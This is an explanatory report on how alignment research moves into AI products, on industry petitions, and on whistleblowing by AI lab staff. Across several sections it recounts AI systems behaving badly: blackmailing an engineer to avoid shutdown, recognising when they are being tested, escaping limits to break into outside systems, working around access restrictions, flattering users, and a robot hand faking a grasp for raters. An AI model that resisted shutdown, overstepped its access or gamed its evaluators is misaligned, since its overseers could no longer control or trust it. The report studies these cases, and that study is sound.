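He found that opening with extinction made people take him less seriously. He compared this to his own doubt when someone says that fertiliser will end civilisation, because he can't think of a detailed way it could happen. It worked better to open with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing why a model does what it does, and extinction often came up half an hour later anyway. Academics took papers more seriously than blog posts, and most of them found deliberate misuse much easier to believe than a system going wrong by itself.

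Hobbhahn stopped trying to convert people and began explaining why some researchers worry, which left listeners freer to draw their own conclusions. But people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on, and some relabeled their existing research as safety work instead. He thought this understandable, since a doctoral student who switches to a field with few established journals and conferences takes a career risk. In a later comment, after talking to more lawmakers and journalists, he guessed that fewer than one person in ten did anything substantial as a result.

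His account is not based on a survey, and he was judging his own success. But it matches Gates's follow-up, in which about half of the researchers reported some effect on their beliefs and only 15% reported doing anything about it.

### New capabilities and incidents

Hobbhahn also noticed that the conversations had become much easier over about three years. He thought he might have become a better speaker, gained status as a doctoral student or lowered his standards, but he also thought AI had become capable enough for people to picture the danger.

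Larger surveys also suggest this. ChatGPT came out between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, and the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Warnings about AI were also widespread in the news in 2023, but forecasts of what machines will be able to do probably depend more on what they can already do than on arguments about their goals. An earlier date doesn't always mean more worry, though, as the UCL answers about AGI showed.

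Personal accounts from 2026 describe similar changes in expectations. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a report on predictions that superintelligent AI could arrive within a year or so, takes its headline from one expert's admission. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions.

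The most detailed account is *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher with more than 15 years in the field. The researcher recalls always believing that some computational processes could steer the world beyond human control, but language models did not seem to be among them. They need enormous amounts of data and learn only superficially after training, so the researcher expected them to become another useful but limited technology. They still have those weaknesses, but the researcher no longer thinks this makes them much less dangerous.

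This researcher now worries most that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker and weaker evidence of how they would behave unobserved. If that is right, it undermines the confidence in testing that several of Gates's interviewees expressed in 2022. A course on alignment in 2015 would have taught the researcher little new, because the information they lacked was about language models and didn't exist yet.

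Ignorance can't have been the obstacle for the industry's leaders either. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than three years passed before leaders of frontier companies began calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* describes these calls as sudden and dates them to after the resignation of a leading Anthropic researcher. New capabilities, the resignation, the summer's incidents and political calculation may all have contributed, but public statements can't show how much each did.

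*Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence that rapid progress worried its signatories than that the incidents involving OpenAI's agents did. The petition came out in July 2026, and its text is about automated AI research and doesn't mention a break-in. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, that agents began escaping their limits inside OpenAI in May and were breaking into other companies by July. They add that OpenAI didn't begin to acknowledge this publicly until the end of July. Some signatories may still have known about the incidents from colleagues.

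Incidents may matter more to people outside the labs. In 2022, some of the researchers who told Gates they weren't interested in alignment said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Such examples now exist, but people can disagree about an incident's cause, as security specialists and alignment researchers did over the break-in at Hugging Face.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the same AI professionals before and after the summer of 2026, though this would have helped to show what the incidents changed. Gates's interviewees are the next best group. *Interviews* reports that 83 of them agreed to share anonymised transcripts, which record what they thought in 2022 and why. If someone interviewed them again, those who expected testing to catch every serious failure could say whether they still do and, if not, what changed their minds.

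## How safety research reaches products and where it stops

Suppose a university group shows that coding agents cheat less when their code is scored during training with tests they can't see. Before this result can protect a company's billing software, a safety researcher at a frontier lab has to reproduce it, the post-training staff have to build hidden tests into the next model's training, and executives have to accept any delay or loss of performance. The company renting the model then has to use it in a way that keeps the benefit. Any of these people can keep the finding from being used, even if they don't dispute it.

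| Step | Who decides | What they need to know | What commonly stops a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| From paper to safety team | The lab's safety researchers | Whether the result holds on the lab's own models | Nobody has time to reproduce it, or nobody can measure the problem |
| From safety team to post-training | Staff who choose training data and rewards | Whether the fix works outside the test, and what it costs in ability | The fix works only on the test, or weakens something customers want |
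| From post-training to release | Executives, with advice from safety staff | How likely and how serious the remaining failures are | A launch date, a competitor, or good results in user trials |
| From release to other products | Managers and engineers at the customer | How the model behaves with their instructions, data and permissions | Too little information from the lab, too little time, or no tool that suits the work |

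The table is simplified. One person may make several of these decisions at a small lab, and many findings start inside a lab rather than at a university.

The shortage of researchers' time may be easing for some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents run the slow loop of proposing a method, running the experiment, and checking that the fix works elsewhere without damaging the model's other abilities. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures. Success at scalable oversight is harder to measure, so findings about it will probably remain slower to check and pass on.

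### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback, now a standard part of post-training, began partly as alignment research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one from each pair. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised until its movements scored well on the predictions. It learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. Engineers had trained machines on people's ratings before, so the idea didn't come entirely from alignment research.

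Five years later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, a language model that often continued a customer's request instead of answering it. Raters preferred answers from a model trained with their feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the new models its default for customers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later that year.

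Safety researchers supported the change because they wanted a way to teach goals they couldn't specify, while product managers wanted a model that answered the question. It cost little, and anyone could see the improvement by trying the model for five minutes. Nobody had to believe superhuman AI was dangerous to support it, and companies that rented the model didn't have to do anything because the change was already built in.

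The method's main weakness, that raters reward what looks right to them, was also visible from the start. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Companies left the harder cases to researchers and adopted the method for work that raters can judge, which is all "alignment" now means in many product teams. Bo and colleagues add that the method treats people as a source of training data and leaves out how the resulting system affects them.

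Some alignment researchers regret this success, arguing that it made language models profitable sooner and so sped up the race to build stronger ones. Christiano replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found other ways to make the models useful, and that researchers needed this basic method before they could work on harder forms of supervision. The disagreement is mainly about how much later the models would have become profitable without the method, which nobody can now measure.

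### From a failed test to the next model

By 2025 the limits of chat-based feedback were showing. Researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies into invented ethical dilemmas, and some of them, including Anthropic's then-newest model family, Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training.

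They considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour while trying to teach good conduct, or the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve other skills. Or safety training might never have covered situations like these, leaving Claude to fall back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about scheming machines. The evidence mostly favoured the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had used ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

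Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient training set, which was quite different from the test, a *user* faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. This set worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size.

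The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. A post-training team that looked only at the blackmail test would have had no reason to prefer it, except that it was trained on less data.

The team also used Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. They trained models on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used a similar method and found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on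 before it. A lab that copies only the last stage of another lab's training may therefore get a different result.

Anthropic has applied what it learned to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months after Claude 4. The people who found the failure worked for the company that trained the model and could retrain it to test their explanations, advantages that university researchers usually lack.

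The low scores may still overstate how well the models behave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two production models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate there was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave another reason to doubt the scores in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had also become far better at recognising when it was being tested.

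In December 2026 Lindsey wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. The update says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These claims are compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, though they seem to contradict it. In that paper, Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods generalise better than others. They tested the methods with three kinds of invented dilemma and a broader audit, mostly on smaller and older models. They also warned that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

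Between the two publications, Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests run with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's testing. Its staff therefore knew about the problems, but training the models had not removed them.

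### Who can stop a release

A known problem can also reach users because nobody tests for it before launch. By 2023, researchers at Anthropic had shown that training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because standard tests and user trials looked good. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on related problems part of the release process.

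Even a clear warning has little effect unless someone has the power to act on it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives expert judgements on nine developers and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. According to the index, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The index also reports that xAI has no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release.

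Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The change is not necessarily cynical, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. But the pledges were meant to tie launches to safety tests, and the change weakens that link. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

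### Awareness and practice in other companies

Companies that build on a lab's model decide how to test and use it, though not whether it is released. Most of the evidence about their practices concerns responsible AI rather than alignment. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review, covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers interviewed practitioners in 106 of the studies, surveyed them in 28 and held workshops in 26. Some studies used more than one method.

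In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without responsible AI duties could usually explain why the subject mattered. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Many of the other comparisons were between different groups of people, so part of the rise in awareness could come from who took part.

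The law seems to have raised practitioners' awareness. Those in Europe were more consistently aware than those elsewhere, and many said they had learned about privacy and security through the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Australian practitioners' awareness reflected their government's AI Ethics Principles, although those are voluntary. The interviewees may be wrong about where they learned an idea, but similar accounts appear in many separate studies.

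Practitioners often did not put what they knew into practice. More than 120 of the 161 papers describe practitioners who lacked the training to do responsible AI work well, including people assigned to it. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, even though a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

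More than 120 papers also report that companies give this work lower priority than building and launching products. Responsible AI teams were understaffed and had to fit their checks into product teams' schedules, which sometimes left time for only a superficial test. Start-ups had even less room for this work than large companies. More than 100 papers describe guidance or tools that were too abstract for daily use. Many tools dealt only with a finished model's outputs, although the important choices about data and goals came earlier.

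These counts show how often researchers reported an obstacle, not how many companies face it. Only 9 studies included participants from Asia, and the reviewers give two incompatible figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% and 38%. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and the reviewers call for research on generative AI and frontier labs. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they see the industry up close, but their employer has a stake in the subject.

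Renting a model adds a difficulty that the older studies rarely covered. The lab may never see how a company uses the model, and the company can't see how the lab trained it. Researchers call this limit on what each can see an "accountability horizon". If the insurance engineer's claims assistant wears customers down, the lab may never find out unless she reports it.

### What outsiders can measure

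For the 2026 index, seven experts graded the nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table gives the overall grades and three of the area grades from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
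| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Each of the top three companies did better on sharing information than on existential safety, a category that includes plans for controlling much more powerful systems. This fits the state of the research, since companies can publish more whenever they choose, but no one yet has a proven method for controlling superhuman AI.

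The grades are the experts' opinions of the evidence, and the experts chose how much weight to give each part. Several of them have publicly urged stricter limits on AI, and a panel more sceptical of such limits might have graded more generously. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their letter grades. A developer that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly, and the grades don't measure how often a company's products cause harm.

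Other audits count documents instead of grading them. On the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies account for some of the fall, so it doesn't show that each company became more secretive. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for public information on 30 prominent AI agents. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

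When a developer doesn't publish a document on a safety test, customers can't compare its agent with another on safety, even though the developer may have run the test. Product teams need developers to supply the information for that comparison.

Publishing more can make a company look worse. Anthropic releases a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months. In October it also published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. In an audit that counted reported incidents, Anthropic would score worse for this than a competitor that never looked for such cases.

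Company policies are easier to count, but outsiders learn less from them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI. A policy shows what a company has agreed to in writing, and the 161 studies suggest how far daily work can fall short of it.

### Neglected research or unhelpful research?

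Companies' neglect of useful research explains the practice gap at release better than a mismatch between much of the research and product teams' questions. OpenAI didn't need a new discovery to test GPT-4o for sycophancy, and the understaffed teams in the review often knew which checks they would have run with more time.

Further from the labs, poor fit explains more of why safety research goes unused. The insurance engineer wants to know whether a particular model, with her instructions and customers, will make legitimate claims harder to pursue. She can learn almost nothing about that from how often a model resorts to blackmail in an invented scenario. She needs a method for testing her own product, and few alignment papers include one she could use in an afternoon.

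Some safety researchers have changed direction for related reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and would instead try to solve important safety problems directly, measuring its progress with experiments. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety teams immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He says the company increasingly needs such work to find out why a model misbehaved and to catch problems that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Both teams work inside frontier labs, so their changes of direction can't be explained simply by outsiders' research going unread.

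Research can also answer a practical question wrongly. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, whose developers assumed that showing people the reasons for a model's output would help them make better decisions. Later experiments with users showed that explanations could make people trust the model too much and make worse decisions. A product team that had ignored the early tools would have lost little. One person Bo and colleagues interviewed complained of an "obsession with a single metric", a fault in research that product teams can easily copy.

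The use of human feedback in training shows that companies adopt research quickly when it improves the product, but they may still neglect research that doesn't. A method that only reduced a rare danger would cost money without improving the product in a way customers would notice, so executives might ignore it even if it suited their engineers perfectly.

Tools that researchers design with practitioners can help show whether poor fit or neglect is the main obstacle. Of the 161 studies in the review, 19 proposed tools or guidance for a particular use, industry or stage of development. One of these tools, Farsight, was developed with 10 practitioners and helps developers consider possible harms while they build a prototype. If poor fit is the main obstacle, teams should keep using such tools after the researchers leave, whereas dropping them as soon as a deadline approaches would suggest neglect.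 Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so there is little evidence either way.

### Rules and deadlines from outside

Outside pressure works better when companies neglect safety research than when the research doesn't suit their work. Practitioners in the review often used the threat of regulation to get money and staff for responsible AI, and some companies wrote policies and created jobs before a law took effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of those frameworks still lack numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

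A company can meet a requirement without changing much. The reviewers cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Employers set up personnel offices and complaint procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith even where employers' practices stayed the same. An AI company could similarly set up a review board that meets regularly but never delays a launch.

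Under the latest pressure from the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised on 3 December 2026 that by 31 December each would set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor to check its models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, they are to announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment in critical areas, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have had an independent committee of its board review compliance.

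The concern about unexpected access closely matches the summer's break-ins. It is much narrower than alignment as researchers use the word, but it gives an auditor something specific to check, such as whether the company logs every outside system its agents reach during testing and who receives the alert.

The effect will probably differ between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have safety teams, so the auditor matters more for them than the team. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which SpaceX owns, so forming one there would be a real change.

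The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting Semafor. Each company also hires its own auditor. The reviewers of responsible AI practice warn that evaluators commissioned by a company are not truly independent, because the company chooses what they assess and on what terms. An auditor would be more useful if it could choose its own tests and publish the results without the company's approval.

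The six companies' commitments don't cover the many businesses that build on their models. Those businesses could still benefit if the audits lead developers to publish which failures they test for and under what conditions. The insurance engineer would then know which tests she still has to run herself.

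## What holds informed workers back, and how some have acted

Dario Amodei has the authority to slow down Anthropic's training of new models. He knows the research and has said that he fears the outcome, so neither ignorance nor doubt about the risk explains why he keeps building. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every AI company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. More than a thousand employees of Anthropic and its rivals also signed, and nearly all have far less power than he does.

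### What the July signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to "support an international effort" to build "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. The signatories' one-sentence request doesn't name the tools, which would probably include ways for outsiders to see how much computing power a company is using and whether its agents are designing new models unsupervised.

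The 1,386 signatories include Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Jon Kutasov also signed. They work on the interpretability and training research that labs try to put into products.

A 28 July copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, which then had 1,134 names, gives totals by employer. Dividing each total by the company's headcount shows roughly what share of its workforce was on the list.

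| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Staff in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | about 5,300 (September) | about 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500 (March) to 8,000 (planned for December) | 4% to 7% |
| Google DeepMind | at most 191 | about 4,000 (March) | at most 5% |

The 191 people signed as Google employees, and some of them work outside DeepMind. Anthropic was growing quickly, so its share in July was probably above 10%. If the later signatories came from the companies in the same proportions, every share would now be about a fifth higher. The share among researchers is unknown, because the list also includes recruiters and sales staff, who may never have read an alignment paper. Some people never sign petitions, so a missing name doesn't mean disagreement.

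Signing the open letter took little courage, because employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names.

The signatories want the option of a pause, but they don't ask any company to slow down now, and they set no date or limit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they "don't want a pause". The Decoder adds that they disagree among themselves, as their published comments show. Leo Gao wants to slow the race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the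 government gets involved, while Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warns that a badly implemented scheme could make matters worse.

In October 2025, campaigners had issued a stricter statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted only six signatories from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind, none of them leaders. Worry had probably grown by July 2026, but the July request was also much milder and had the employers' approval, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure how much.

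Workers have made more specific demands of their own employers on other subjects. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* describes a February 2026 letter in which hundreds of people asked their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. A chief executive can meet that demand by turning down one customer, but cannot deliver an international system for pacing AI.

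### Why neither company slows down first

In this hypothetical, two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to race or slow down. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists A's first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing ahead and taking B's customers. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by keeping up. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

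A penalty can change the result. Suppose an agreement takes 2 points from any company that races. Racing then scores 2 instead of 4 against a rival that slows down, and −1 instead of 1 against one that races, so slowing down is better in both cases. But if inspectors catch only 40% of violations, the average penalty falls to 0.8 points and racing is better again (3.2 versus 3 if the rival slows down, 0.2 versus 0 if it races). This is why the signatories want technical tools as well as promises. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar case in June, arguing that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown needs several labs in several countries, each able to verify that the others have stopped.

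The table also assumes that each company would most like to race while its rival slows down. A chief executive who believes that racing could kill everyone might rank a joint slowdown first. If the 3s and 4s in the table change places, A does better by slowing down whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Companies with those preferences would slow down without a penalty if they had good reason to trust each other.

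Some leaders now talk as if they were in this second game. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Amodei published an essay in September calling for a deliberate slowdown, and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. It is less clear whether their companies act that way. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Such audits are the kind of check that would let rivals trust one another, though a company might oppose a badly drafted bill and still want inspections.

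Real companies also face more than one rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US can't pause because China won't. Investors add pressure too. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

### One employee's decision

A post-training engineer who wants another month of tests before a release can keep quiet, object inside the company, object in public, or resign. Objecting in public or resigning can cost the engineer a lot of money.

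Frontier labs pay partly in shares that employees receive only after a set time. An engineer loses these shares if she leaves early, and profits from them if she stays and the company grows quickly. If she is in the US on an H-1B work visa and loses her job, she normally has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. She would probably look for that sponsor among her old employer's few competitors, which might not want to hire a public critic either.

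Her departure may also achieve very little. If she does one five-hundredth of her company's research and it takes three months to replace her, the company loses a little over four hours of progress. AI is changing how much each departure matters. In an internal Anthropic survey in March, reported by Quartz, the median employee estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. For now, that may mean each departure slows the company more, but her leaving will have almost no effect on its progress once agents can do the research without her.

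A group could achieve more, but each member has a reason to leave the sacrifice to the others. Suppose the company would change course only if at least 200 researchers quit. The engineer values that change at 10 points and would lose 5 by quitting. If she quits and too few colleagues join her, she loses 5 points and changes nothing. If 200 others quit, she gets the 10 points and can keep her job. Quitting makes her better off only if exactly 199 others quit, so she does better by staying unless she thinks that is more likely than not.

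Speaking in public is different because a worker's replacement can't take back what the worker said. But few people can predict whether anyone will listen.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had signed the July statement. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

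According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also thought Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab.

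Leaving cost him money, though less than it might have. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still held shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. His posts expressed a fear that competitive pressure would eventually make it do so.

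Several people who kept their jobs agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team said, speaking for herself, that the industry needed to slow down. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

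Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). This is one person's impression, and people who joined early may already have been more worried. If it is accurate, though, teaching junior staff about alignment would bring their opinions closer to those of managers who already feel unable to stop. Coxon had made a related claim, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but "express fear privately".

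Frontier-lab staff had already resigned over safety or issued a joint warning at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). People who left earlier often went on to work for a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, which gave OpenAI a rival to race against. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, publicly criticizing its safety culture, and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Coxon, by contrast, said he was leaving the industry.

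### Those who rejected the warning

Jensen Huang of Nvidia had called talk of human extinction "complete nonsense" in July. Two days after Coxon's posts, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were discussing cybersecurity so much because the industry was about to launch products. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang sells more chips if AI grows with few restrictions, though a business professor quoted there considers his optimism genuine. Huang's explanation doesn't fit a pretraining researcher who gave up his shares and left the industry, though it might fit a company that sells security software.

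Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated attempt to make the technology sound powerful before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product is a risky way to sell shares, though fear may well attract some of them. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, also gives similar odds.

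Researchers' objections are about the danger itself. Gary Marcus takes AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any probability put on catastrophe is a wild guess and considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Both could know the alignment research well and still hold these views.

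A common reply to Marcus is that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. The analogy holds only if AI systems will be far more capable than people and will pursue aims that conflict with theirs. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, argues that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without much better alignment, and that most people could then die. His argument requires no particular weapon, but it assumes that current methods will lead to superintelligence, which many researchers doubt.

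Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, called the reaction a "doom loop" and said that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could limit the harm. At the time, his department was in court with Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's models.

Forlini (2026) made a more practical complaint, that Coxon never told people what to do. Coxon did favour a coordinated slowdown, but did not say who would have to agree to it or how anyone would enforce it.

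### Whistleblower protection since 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. Two of the named signatories, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, also signed the July 2026 statement.

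The letter came after Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI made departing employees choose between a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former staff from it. Later that year it published its internal policy for raising concerns.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who manage critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who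 made the report on what the company has done about it.

SB 53 would probably have done little for Coxon, because he trained models rather than managing safety risks, made his case on social media, and had no specific incident to report. The 2024 signatories had already argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct no law yet regulated. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would cover more AI workers, including contractors, and protect reports of serious dangers even when nobody had broken a law.

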